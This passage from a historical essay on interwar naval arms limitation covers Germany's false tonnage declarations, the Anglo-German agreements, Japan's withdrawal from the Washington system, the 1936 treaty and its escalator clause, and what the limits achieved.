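The First Lord of the Admiralty replied that France had signed the 1930 treaty but never ratified it (Hansard, 1935). Italy had already begun two large *Littorio*-class battleships in 1934, and Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes the French ship, *Richelieu*, as the answer to them.

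Germany then copied the French. Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy from 1928 to 1943, testified at his postwar trial in Nuremberg that the navy modelled *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* on *Dunkerque*, and chose 15-inch guns for *Bismarck* after learning that *Richelieu* would have them (*Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, Battleship Bismarck Website).

*Deutschland* was one of several causes of this competition. France was also competing with Italy, and its battleships were old. But France did not use its right to build new ones until the German ship appeared, and it cited that ship as its reason.

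### The submarine office in The Hague

Germany kept its submarine designers at work abroad. In 1922 three German shipyards, with secret support from the navy, set up a company in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (engineering office for shipbuilding), or IvS. The company was legally Dutch, but its engineers were German. It sold submarine designs to foreign navies.

Yards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built boats from its plans. German engineers and officers took part in the boats' trials, so the navy gained experience with crews and engines as well as drawings. A small boat built in Finland became the model for Germany's Type II submarine, and a larger one built at Cádiz in Spain for its Type I. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* indexes trial evidence about submarines built abroad for the navy between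 1927 and 1931.

Article 191 forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". Designing a submarine in The Hague for the Finnish navy arguably did not break the wording of the article, though it plainly defeated its purpose. Early in 1935, Germany began assembling submarines at Kiel, which no such argument could justify. It commissioned the first of them on 29 June, eleven days after Britain had agreed that Germany could have submarines.

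The navy saw its own conduct as evading the Versailles Treaty, not interpreting it. It later compiled a history of these evasions, and a trial transcript on PHDN, a French history website, includes the table of contents. The chapter on 1919 covers the "first efforts to circumvent the Versailles Treaty and to limit its effects".

### The agreement of June 1935

Hitler told Raeder in February 1933 that he wanted no trouble with Britain and would prove it by agreeing to a fixed ratio between the two fleets. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was rearming. Joachim von Ribbentrop led a delegation to London, where talks began on 4 June, according to the US State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*. Two weeks later the governments exchanged notes, which are printed in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935).

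The German fleet could never exceed 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany would keep to the ratio whatever other countries built, though it could ask Britain to review the situation if another power's shipbuilding violently upset the balance. In principle the 35 per cent applied to each type of ship separately.

Submarines had their own rule. Germany had a right to as much submarine tonnage as Britain, but promised to stay at 45 per cent unless it gave notice and discussed the matter first. It still had to keep the whole fleet within 35 per cent, so extra submarines would use up tonnage from other types. Applied to the British totals then in force, the ratio gave:

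| | British total (tons) | German share (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 51,380 |
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines, at 45 per cent | 52,700 | 23,715 |

The agreement ended the Versailles naval limits as far as Britain was concerned, although they technically remained in force for the other parties to the peace treaty. Germany gave up little in exchange. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that German yards would have needed many years to pass the 35 per cent limit even without an agreement. It thought Hitler's main aims were to end Germany's diplomatic isolation and weaken cooperation between Britain and France.

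### The agreement of July 1937

The 1935 notes set no maximum size for a ship. A second agreement, signed on 17 July 1937 and in force from November, brought Germany under the qualitative limits of the 1936 London treaty, including a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship. Each government had to report its building programme in the first four months of every year and give details of large ships at least four months before laying them down.

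The agreement also let a government exceed the limits if it went to war, if another power built a larger ship, or if its national security required it, as long as it notified the other party. Germany could therefore have tried to justify a larger battleship openly, but it kept declaring 35,000 tons for ships it knew to be heavier.

On 28 April 1939, Hitler denounced the 1935 agreement and the exchange of information under the 1937 agreement. Britain pointed out in its reply, WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*, that neither agreement let one party end it alone.

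### Declared and true weights

The attaché declared *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and the first heavy cruisers to the Admiralty on 13 November 1935. The declared figures below come from Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) and *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025), and from the Nuremberg evidence. *Bismarck*'s completed weight in the table is converted from the 43,978 metric tons given in the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck vs Prince of Wales*. *Hipper*'s completed weight is a rounded published figure and is less certain than the others.

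| | Declared (tons) | German navy's own figure, February 1938 | Standard displacement as completed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 32,100 | 23% |
| *Admiral Hipper* | 10,000 | – | About 14,000 | About 40% |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 43,300 | 24% |

The middle column comes from a navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 that prosecutors produced at Nuremberg. It lists true and notified figures side by side. The length and beam are the same in both, but the notified draught is false. Germany declared a draught of 7.50 metres for *Scharnhorst*, which drew 8.55, and 7.90 metres for *Bismarck*, which would draw 8.69.

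Raeder admitted the violation but denied planning it. He testified that the navy would have few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible. It therefore added bulkheads during construction, which made the ships heavier and deeper. The designers also had not built heavy warships for many years. He regretted the extra draught because the mouths of Germany's North Sea rivers are shallow.

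Some growth of this kind is likely, since both battleships gained weight after February 1938, but it cannot explain most of the excess. According to NavWeaps, *Bismarck* was already 7,600 tons over the limit while the navy was considering ways to make her lighter. The memorandum also covers a later battleship, not yet begun, that would displace 56,200 tons. The officers set out three possible false declarations for her, of 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons, each with a shallower draught to match.

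According to the memorandum, one navy office justified the deception by arguing that Germany should never declare a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

Raeder also claimed that Germany had stayed within its total tonnage. Using the navy's own 1938 figures for the four battleships, the claim holds:

| | Declared (tons) | True (tons) |
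|---|---|---|
| Three armoured ships | 30,000 | 34,490 |
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 52,000 | 62,600 |
| *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | 70,000 | 83,400 |
| Total | 152,000 | 180,490 |
| Left from 183,750 | 31,750 | 3,260 |

The false declarations still helped Germany under the total tonnage limits, because they left enough declared tonnage unused for most of another battleship. Germany planned five heavy cruisers of the *Hipper* type, which at 14,000 tons each would have come to 70,000 tons, exceeding its allowance of 51,380. It had finished only one when the war began.

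### Why the Admiralty accepted the figures

In May 1936 a member of Parliament asked about reports that Germany had built or was building 36 submarines, although it had previously published a figure of 28. Lord Stanley answered for the Admiralty that it had "no reason to believe" Germany was exceeding the agreement (Hansard, 1936). That December the First Lord, Sir Samuel Hoare, who had signed the British note as foreign secretary, told the Commons that, according to official information, Germany was building two battleships of 26,000 tons (Hansard, 1936).

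The Admiralty had little to check this against. *Scharnhorst* entered service in January 1939 and *Bismarck* in August 1940, so nobody outside Germany could observe either ship at sea while the 1937 agreement was new. The declared dimensions were also consistent with the declared weights. Together they imply a block coefficient of 0.50 or 0.51 for *Graf Spee*, *Hipper*, *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck*, which is low for a battleship but not impossible.

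British constructors noticed *Bismarck*'s unusual shape. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, the Director of Naval Construction took her broad beam and shallow draught as a sign that Germany meant to use her mainly in the Baltic. The inference was reasonable, since Raeder's navy did want shallow ships for its own coast, but it gave the Admiralty an innocent explanation for a stated draught that was partly false.

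This does not explain the case of *Graf Spee*. She was 2,340 tons over her declared weight when she represented Germany at King George VI's coronation review in 1937, where she lay among British warships. As with *Gorizia*, her draught alone was not enough to prove the excess.

Some people suspected fraud at the time. *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo, 1996), which examines the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939, takes its title from one such suspicion. But suspicion alone was a poor basis for an accusation, which could have ended the agreement.

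The Admiralty had good reasons to want the agreement to last. In *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, Maiolo argues that its enthusiasm was not simple appeasement and that the policy was far more rational and complex than earlier historians had thought. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also traces British interest to the Admiralty, which wanted concrete information about German shipbuilding and hoped to avoid a race in numbers. Of the interwar agreements the agency studied, this was the only one initiated by naval officers rather than politicians.

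The ratio suited a navy that might have to fight in two oceans. Japan's capital-ship allowance was still 315,000 tons, so together the two possible enemies would have:

315,000 + 183,750 = 498,750 tons, against Britain's 525,000

That left Britain a thin margin, and none if Italy joined them, but its position would have been worse without a limit on Germany.

Dividing the ratio by type also helped Britain. A German navy free to use all its tonnage for armoured ships, cruisers and submarines could have built a fleet for attacking British trade. With 35 per cent of each type, it would build a smaller copy of the British fleet, which the Royal Navy was better prepared to fight. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises Maiolo as arguing that Hitler ignored his naval staff's advice and that this helped Britain.

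Maiolo's account of British aims suggests why the Admiralty was slow to challenge the German figures. The Admiralty wanted other navies to accept limits on ship size and to exchange building plans, and Germany was an important participant. Proof that *Bismarck* weighed 42,000 tons would have endangered that system and raised awkward questions about Britain's own new 35,000-ton battleships.

The Admiralty got more of what it wanted on the size of the German fleet than on information about its ships. Germany reported the types, lengths and beams of its large ships fairly accurately, but gave false tonnages and draughts. When war began in September 1939, Germany had completed only two of its four new battleships and was still well below 35 per cent of British capital-ship tonnage.

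## How the treaties ended, 1934–1939

Japan ended the Washington treaty by giving the notice that Article XXIII required, on 29 December 1934. The limits on all five navies expired two years later, along with the quotas agreed in 1930. Britain, the United States and France then agreed to keep limits on the size of individual ships, and these lasted until the war.

### The factions in the Japanese navy

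Japanese naval officers had disagreed about the treaties since 1922. The treaty faction was strongest in the Navy Ministry, which ran the navy's budget and administration. Its members preferred a fixed ratio because they thought Japan could not afford a race with the much richer United States. The fleet faction was strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war and wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses the navy's own records to trace the dispute up to a violent clash over the London treaty of 1930. According to a Japan Society review of one of his books, Asada sees Kato Tomosaburo, who died in 1923, as the navy's last effective leader.

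The 1930 treaty gave Japan almost 70 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi supporting it. Its opponents included Kato Kanji, by then chief of the General Staff, his deputy Suetsugu Nobumasa, and Admiral Togo Heihachiro, who had beaten the Russian fleet in 1905. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, sided with them.

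Kato turned a dispute about cruisers into a constitutional one. The emperor was supreme commander, and the chief of the General Staff could advise him directly. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how Kato tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty. The navy then claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of command by signing the treaty despite the naval chief of staff's objections. If that claim had prevailed, no government could have limited the navy without the General Staff's consent.

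Hamaguchi won and Japan ratified the treaty, but the navy demanded 500 million yen in compensation for the quotas and would not go below 378 million. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers killed a later prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, even though he had led the Seiyukai's attack on the treaty.

The Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 had set Japan against the United States and the League of Nations. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate in these years. From mid-1933 it tried to regain control by publishing many booklets and pamphlets. Many of the treaty faction's senior officers retired in 1933 and 1934. Okada Keisuke, the prime minister when Japan gave notice, was an admiral who had supported the 1930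 treaty.

American shipbuilding also helped the fleet faction. The United States had stayed below its quotas for years, but in March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to them, which meant Japan's actual strength relative to the American fleet would fall towards the treaty ratio. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, considers withdrawal rational for the navy, whose duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country. He blames long-standing faults in Japan's civil-military relations for letting the navy impose that view on leaders who should have put diplomacy first.

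### The demand for parity

Japan's ambassador in Washington explained the decision in a note published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. The decision caused rejoicing in Tokyo, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), and the navy radioed the news to all its squadrons and bases.

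Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a common upper limit, a total that every navy could build up to. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) quotes Admiral Nagano Osami, who led Japan's delegation to the next London conference, as calling an inferior ratio "a source of permanent and profound discontent". The United States objected on geographic grounds. According to a press report in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, experts on both sides accepted that under the existing ratio neither country could successfully attack the other. A Japanese fleet equal to the American one would have dominated the western Pacific, because the United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend and would have been fighting far from its bases.

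By leaving, Japan lost the freeze on American and British bases in the Pacific, which expired with the treaty. The New Zealand Herald thought this freeze was worth more to Japan than the freedom to build large battleships.

The American government did not treat the notice as a breach. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. An American telegram from about the same time, in the records of the US State Department, distinguished between Japan's withdrawal, which was legal, and its violation of the Nine Power Treaty, which protected China.

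The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. The other powers would not accept a common upper limit, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

### The treaty of March 1936

The United States, France and the British Empire signed a new treaty on 25 March. Italy refused, largely because it was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia. Without Japan, the others had no prospect of agreeing on fleet totals, so the treaty limited only individual ships.

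The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships but limited their guns to 14 inches. It lowered the limit for aircraft carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000. The parties could not begin any heavy cruisers, or any light cruisers above 8,000 tons, until 1943.

They also agreed to build nothing between a cruiser and a battleship in those years. A ship with guns above 8 inches had to displace at most 8,000 tons or at least 17,500. That ruled out another *Deutschland* and any 15,000-ton cruiser.

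The reporting rules changed more than the limits did. Previously, each party reported a ship when it laid her down. Now it had to report an annual building programme and give details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel, a system of advance notice that Germany also accepted in 1937. The details included engine power, speed and the number of guns and torpedo tubes, but not armour. If designers made an important change before work began, the navy had to report it and wait another four months. Other governments could therefore respond to an announced design instead of guessing, but they still had no right to inspect the ship.

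Several clauses let a party escape the limits:

| Article | Reason for using it | What the party could do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Another country's cruiser building affected its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with either 6-inch or 8-inch guns |
| 24 | It was at war | Suspend any of its obligations |
| 25 | A country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty, after three months for consultation |
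| 26 | Some other change affected its security | Depart from its building programme for the current year, after three months for consultation |

### How Britain ended up with the smallest guns

If any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches.

Britain nearly got every government to accept the limit. Early in 1937, Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted it, with an exception for two Soviet ships. The British planned to ask Tokyo whether it wanted to be the only government opposed. Japan declined to accept the limit on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937). A member of Parliament suggested that the 1936 treaty was now practically worthless, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, disagreed.

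By then Britain had committed to the smaller gun. It laid down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the pause in battleship building ended. They were the first ships in a programme, approved a year earlier, for ten new battleships by 1940–41, according to the Navy General Board, a naval-history site. Changing to larger guns would have delayed the first ships by about eighteen months.

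The United States could wait for Japan's decision on the 14-inch limit because it had designed *North Carolina* so that its three turrets, each with four 14-inch guns, could be replaced by turrets with three 16-inch guns each. When Japan refused the limit, the navy switched to the 16-inch guns.

### The inquiry of February 1938

Japan stopped exchanging naval information with Britain when the old treaties expired, as the First Lord of the Admiralty confirmed in the Evening Post's *Naval Intentions* (1937). One of the rumours that replaced this information put Japan's new battleships at 43,000 tons. A cable in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* repeated a claim that the Japanese navy had tested model hulls for ships of up to 46,000 tons.

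On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan whether it was building ships over the 1936 limits. Eden told the Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of such ships (Hansard, 1938). In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain asked for an answer by 20 February and said it would assume the reports were true if Japan did not reply or gave no assurances.

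Japan refused a week later. In its reply, quoted in ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, it argued that the "mere communication of information" would not produce fair disarmament without limits on total strength. An accompanying statement added that a country with a smaller navy could not safely disclose its plans. The government also objected that it was illogical to infer oversized ships from its silence.

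The argument about totals had some merit. If battleships were limited to 35,000 tons each, the United States and Britain could use their greater wealth to build more, and Japan could not make up the difference with larger ships. But this disadvantage also gave Japan a strong motive to build the larger ships it would not discuss, and when it replied, the battleship *Yamato* had been under construction at Kure for three months.

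Japan's ambassador in London then asked the Foreign Office in confidence what assurances would satisfy the three governments. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British wanted a statement that Japan had built no ships over the limits, was building none and did not intend to. They also wanted Japan's maximum tonnages and gun calibres, but were willing to keep these figures from the public. Nothing came of the approach, and with *Yamato* under construction, Japan could not truthfully have given the assurance.

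### Raising the limit without proof

Article 25 applied only if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. The French government had not been able to confirm the reports either.

The *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* sets out a disagreement over how to escape the treaty limits between the navy and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London. Davis thought the government could not certify that Japan had broken the limits, so it should use Article 26, which required only a change affecting American security. He also wanted to act with Britain and lift the limits only for the types of ship the United States meant to build. The navy preferred to act alone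 and lift the limits on every type. It favoured Article 25 because the release from the size limits would last longer than a year.

The governments settled on Article 25 and relied on Japan's refusal instead of proof. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested telling the other parties that the refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain and the United States gave notice on these grounds in notes published on 1 April, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

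The reporting system had made openness normal among its members, so they took Japan's secrecy as a sign that it was building ships larger than 35,000 tons, even though Japan owed them no information. They were right, but they would have reached the same conclusion if Japan had been secretly building 35,000-ton ships.

The parties then had to choose a new limit. Hull at first wanted none, so that the United States could build whatever it thought necessary. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that in April the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without one, other European navies would build larger ships of every type. In May Hull agreed to a limit but would accept nothing below 45,000 tons. Britain reportedly wanted no more than 42,500.

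The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that set the battleship limit at 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches. According to Hansard, the First Lord, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that the tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the three could agree on, and promised that Britain would stay within 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, and Italy joined the three-power protocol that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The escalator clause had let battleships grow by 29 per cent while the other limits and the exchange of information continued.

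### Four battleships

The displacements here are rounded published figures for the completed ships. Salvo weights are for armour-piercing shells.

| | Main guns | Salvo (pounds) | Speed (knots) | Standard displacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* (Britain) | 10 × 14-inch | 15,900 | 28 | 36,700 |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | 9 × 16-inch | 24,300 | 28 | 36,600 |
| *Littorio* (Italy) | 9 × 15-inch | 17,600 | 30 | 40,700 |
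| *Yamato* (Japan) | 9 × 18.1-inch | 29,000 | 27 | 64,000 |

British designers first planned twelve guns for *King George V*, but gave up two to allow for thicker armour. She had the lightest salvo of the four but was well protected for her size. *North Carolina*'s designers had armoured her against 14-inch shells, and when the navy enlarged her guns, it could not thicken the armour to match within 35,000 tons. The next American class, the *South Dakota*s, used a shorter hull to fit both 16-inch guns and armour against 16-inch shells into the same nominal tonnage.

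*King George V* and *North Carolina* were both about 5 per cent over 35,000 tons when completed, but by then neither excess broke the treaty. Britain was at war when *King George V* entered service in late 1940, and the American limit had been 45,000 tons for nearly three years when *North Carolina* entered service in 1941.

*Littorio* is harder to excuse because Italy laid her down in 1934, when the Washington limit still applied, and declared her at 35,000 tons. She was about 5,700 tons heavier than that, an excess of 16 per cent, which is close to the percentage by which Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded their own limit. The extra weight helped her combine heavy guns and thick armour with the highest speed of the four.

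Japan broke no treaty by building *Yamato*, by far the largest of the ships. The General Staff asked for designs in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, but the treaty did not forbid design work. Construction began in November 1937, ten months after the limits expired. Japanese planners reasoned that an American ship able to match *Yamato*, which was about 127 feet wide, would not fit through the Panama Canal's 110-foot-wide locks.

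Secrecy worked well for Japan. Even the report of 46,000-ton models was 18,000 tons below *Yamato*'s actual displacement, so the new 45,000-ton limit was too low for the other powers to match her. But her advantage in guns was smaller than her advantage in size. With the heavy shell that the US Navy adopted, *North Carolina* fired 84 per cent of *Yamato*'s salvo weight on 57 per cent of her displacement.

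### What ended the system

Britain went to war with Germany on 3 September 1939 and stopped observing the limits. Article 24 of the 1936 treaty let a country at war suspend its obligations, and the parties were then to agree on a date for restoring them after the fighting. The treaty had no clause for denouncing it before it expired at the end of 1942, although writers often call Britain's action a denunciation. The parties had also planned to consider a new conference in 1941, but it never met.

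The quotas ended in 1936, and the war ended what was left of the system. Cheating does little to explain why the quotas ended. No government gave a violation as its reason for leaving, and most violations were still secret. The British did not discover that *Gorizia* was overweight until twenty months after Japan gave notice that it would leave. An accusation did lead to a change in the limits in 1938, but it concerned ships that Japan was free to build.

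The limits on total tonnage for capital ships and carriers ended when they did because Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing. The United States and Britain wanted to keep the limits, but neither would renew them without Japan.

Japan withdrew mainly for political reasons. Kato Kanji and his allies had made much the same complaint about the ratio in 1922 and 1930, and lost both times. By 1934 Japan had occupied Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League, assassins had killed politicians, and the admirals who defended the treaties were leaving the service. The American decision to build up to the treaty limits made the old complaint more persuasive, but the fleet faction also faced much weaker opposition at home. Italy's behaviour fits the same pattern. It refused to sign the 1936 treaty during the dispute over Ethiopia, then joined in December 1938, after relations with Britain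 had improved.

The treaties had contributed to the political change in Japan. The ratio gave the fleet faction a grievance the public could easily understand, and the fight over the 1930 quotas turned that grievance into a campaign against civilian control of the navy.

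## What the limits achieved and what they did not

The treaties' clearest effect was on battleships. In November 1921 the American, Japanese and British navies had 26 capital ships under construction or on order. They finished only seven, four of them as aircraft carriers.

| | Under construction or on order, November 1921 | Finished as battleships | Finished as carriers | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
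| United States | 15 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Japan | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Britain | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 3 | 4 | 19 |

In March 1923, five months before the treaty took effect, Leo Amery, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the United States had stopped work on eleven capital ships (Hansard (1923)).

The navies also scrapped many older ships. William Bridgeman, a later First Lord, put the British total at twenty in Hansard (1926), and said none of them had been in full commission during the conference. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of old and unfinished ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The total of about 1.78 million tons is only 5 per cent less than Hughes had proposed in his opening speech.

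Between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began building only two battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. By contrast, the five signatories had begun 44 cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns by the end of 1930, though no navy had begun one before the treaty.

A. V. Alexander gave Parliament figures, printed in Hansard's *Naval Armaments*, that show how the fleets changed overall. They cover every type from capital ships to submarines and are given in normal tons, which include some fuel.

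| | November 1918 | January 1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Commonwealth | 2,565,586 | 1,252,898 | −51% |
| United States | 1,099,887 | 1,204,457 | +10% |
| Japan | 660,776 | 807,052 | +22% |
| France | 669,536 | 495,673 | −26% |
| Italy | 379,624 | 311,021 | −18% |
| Total | 5,375,409 | 4,071,101 | −24% |

The treaty accounts for only part of this fall. The first column shows the fleets at their wartime size, and Britain would have disposed of hundreds of small wartime vessels anyway. But the 1930 total was also 13 per cent below that of August 1914, before the war enlarged the fleets.

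### What the governments saved

Britain's four cancelled ships would have cost about £30 million, and Bridgeman reckoned that the government had saved all but £2 million of it. He put the cost of keeping such ships in full commission at roughly £500,000 a year each, or £2 million for all four. Scrapping the old ships saved less than their number suggests. A capital ship in reserve cost about £100,000 a year, so the saving on twenty of them was at most:

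20 × £100,000 = £2 million a year

Against these savings, Britain had to pay for *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed about that low until 1934, according to Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who wrote about the treaties for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1991. This comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect because 1918 was a war year. Congress had also started cutting before Hughes made his proposal. It had rejected Wilson's 1919 programme, slowed work on the 1916 ships and cut funding for crews below what the existing fleet needed.

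In Japan, Takahashi Korekiyo, then both prime minister and finance minister, told parliament that the conference would let the government cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future" (The National Interest). The International Churchill Society (2012) lists slow growth, high unemployment, heavy debt and an overvalued currency as reasons British governments refused the navy money. All three governments wanted to spend less, and the treaty made that safer by limiting their rivals as well.

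### Which limits held navies back

The battleship limits constrained all three of the largest navies, which would otherwise have exceeded them, but the limits on other ships mostly constrained Japan.

Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines between 1923 and 1932. In 1936 the United States still had more than 50,000 tons of its carrier allowance unused, and Arms Control Wonk notes that under that year's building plans, the country would not reach full treaty strength until 1942. Hall finds that Britain also stayed below its quotas for smaller ships until almost the end, while Japan was at or near its limit in every class.

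Hall gives several reasons for the American and British restraint. Neither government expected a war soon, and a ship built later would be newer when the navy needed it. Each approaching conference might also lower the limits, which would waste money spent on building up to the old ones. Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929 partly because it hoped other countries would do the same.

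The treaties seem to have constrained Japan even after the first cuts in capital ships, although Hall thinks they did little to limit its strength from then on. The Japanese navy understated the tonnage of the *Mogami*s, squeezed a second hangar onto *Ryujo* and designed tenders that it could turn into carriers. It would have had little reason to do so if the limits didn't hinder it. Hall also records that Japan's 1931 and 1934 programmes included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the quotas expired.

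The Washington treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, and by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or building, against 155,000 for the United States, according to Hoffman. The 1930 treaty set a quota, which stopped Japan from adding any more heavy cruisers while the Americans caught up.

### How many of the 1921 ships would have been built anyway

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks*, a study of arms control, that domestic politics would have stopped the battleship race without a treaty, which "may have been, in reality, irrelevant". John Maurer disputes this in Goldstein and Maurer. Lloyd George tried twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the United States, at the Paris peace conference and by sending Lord Grey to Washington. Both attempts failed, so a shared wish to save money was not enough. By 1921 the British government had resigned itself to building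 at least eight new capital ships. Winston Churchill, then a minister, wanted about four a year for four or five years.

Timing also mattered, because a ship becomes harder to abandon as more money goes into it. Maurer estimates that after another year of work, five American *South Dakota*-class battleships and two battlecruisers would probably have been more than half finished. At about 43,000 tons each, the seven ships would have totaled about 300,000 tons, nearly as much as the treaty allowed for Japan's whole battle fleet.

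A rough range for the treaty's effect in the 1920s comes from comparing the five capital ships that the three navies completed (two American, one Japanese, and the British *Nelson* and *Rodney*) with low and high estimates of what they would have built without a treaty. The low estimate is that they would have finished only the three American and three Japanese ships nearest completion, plus the four British ships that Parliament had voted for. The high estimate is that they would have finished everything under way or on order.

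Low estimate: 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 ships, or 5 more than they built

High estimate: 26 ships, or 21 more than they built

The true number could be above this range, since Japan had planned eight more ships and Britain another four, or below it, since Congress or Parliament might have refused to pay even for the ships in the low estimate. The Japanese navy had also drawn up smaller versions of the eight-eight fleet, with four or six battlecruisers instead of eight. Still, Berkowitz's claim holds only if all three countries would have stopped almost at once, each without knowing whether the others would.

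The conference could also have produced a weaker treaty. Most people involved expected any agreement to let the United States finish its 1916 ships and the others build to match. Maurer considers such a managed build-up more likely than the cuts Hughes obtained, and compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which let the United States and the Soviet Union deploy many new nuclear weapons. Much of the reduction therefore came from the terms Hughes chose.

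The historian Corelli Barnett thought Britain would have been better off if the talks had failed, and called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He wanted Britain to have built new capital ships and kept its alliance with Japan, which it gave up at Washington. Hall reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that Britain would have lost a naval race with the United States at enormous cost, and that by accepting equality it gave up first place with little friction. He admits that equal fleets favoured the Americans in practice, because Britain had to spread its ships around the world. Barnett's alternative depends on Britain keeping up in a race that its prime minister feared it would lose, against a country it owed money to and might need in a war.

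### Did the treaties leave Britain and the United States unready?

Hoffman wanted to persuade American admirals to consider limits on the American and Soviet navies, and he argued that the interwar treaties had mostly helped the United States. He calculated that Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength without a treaty, so letting it have 60 per cent conceded little. Adding the tonnage that Hughes proposed to keep to the tonnage he proposed to scrap gives almost the same figure:

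Japan: 299,700 + 448,928 = 748,628 tons

United States: 500,650 + 845,740 = 1,346,390 tons

748,628 ÷ 1,346,390 = 55.6 per cent

This tonnage comparison treats old and new battleships as equal, ton for ton, and leaves out the eight ships that Japan had only planned. It also ignores the American promise not to fortify Guam and the Philippines, which hurt the US Navy more than losing five percentage points of tonnage would have.

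Hoffman's argument that the pause in battleship building helped the US Navy develop aircraft carriers is better. In the 1920s the navy's General Board asked Congress for carriers but ranked them last among its requests, with battleship modernisation first. In 1934, when it expected the limits to end, it sought seven battleships and one carrier. Without the pause, the navy would probably have spent much of its money on battleships, and *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have been battlecruisers. But the pause also led Japan to convert *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which it had begun as capital ships, into carriers, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

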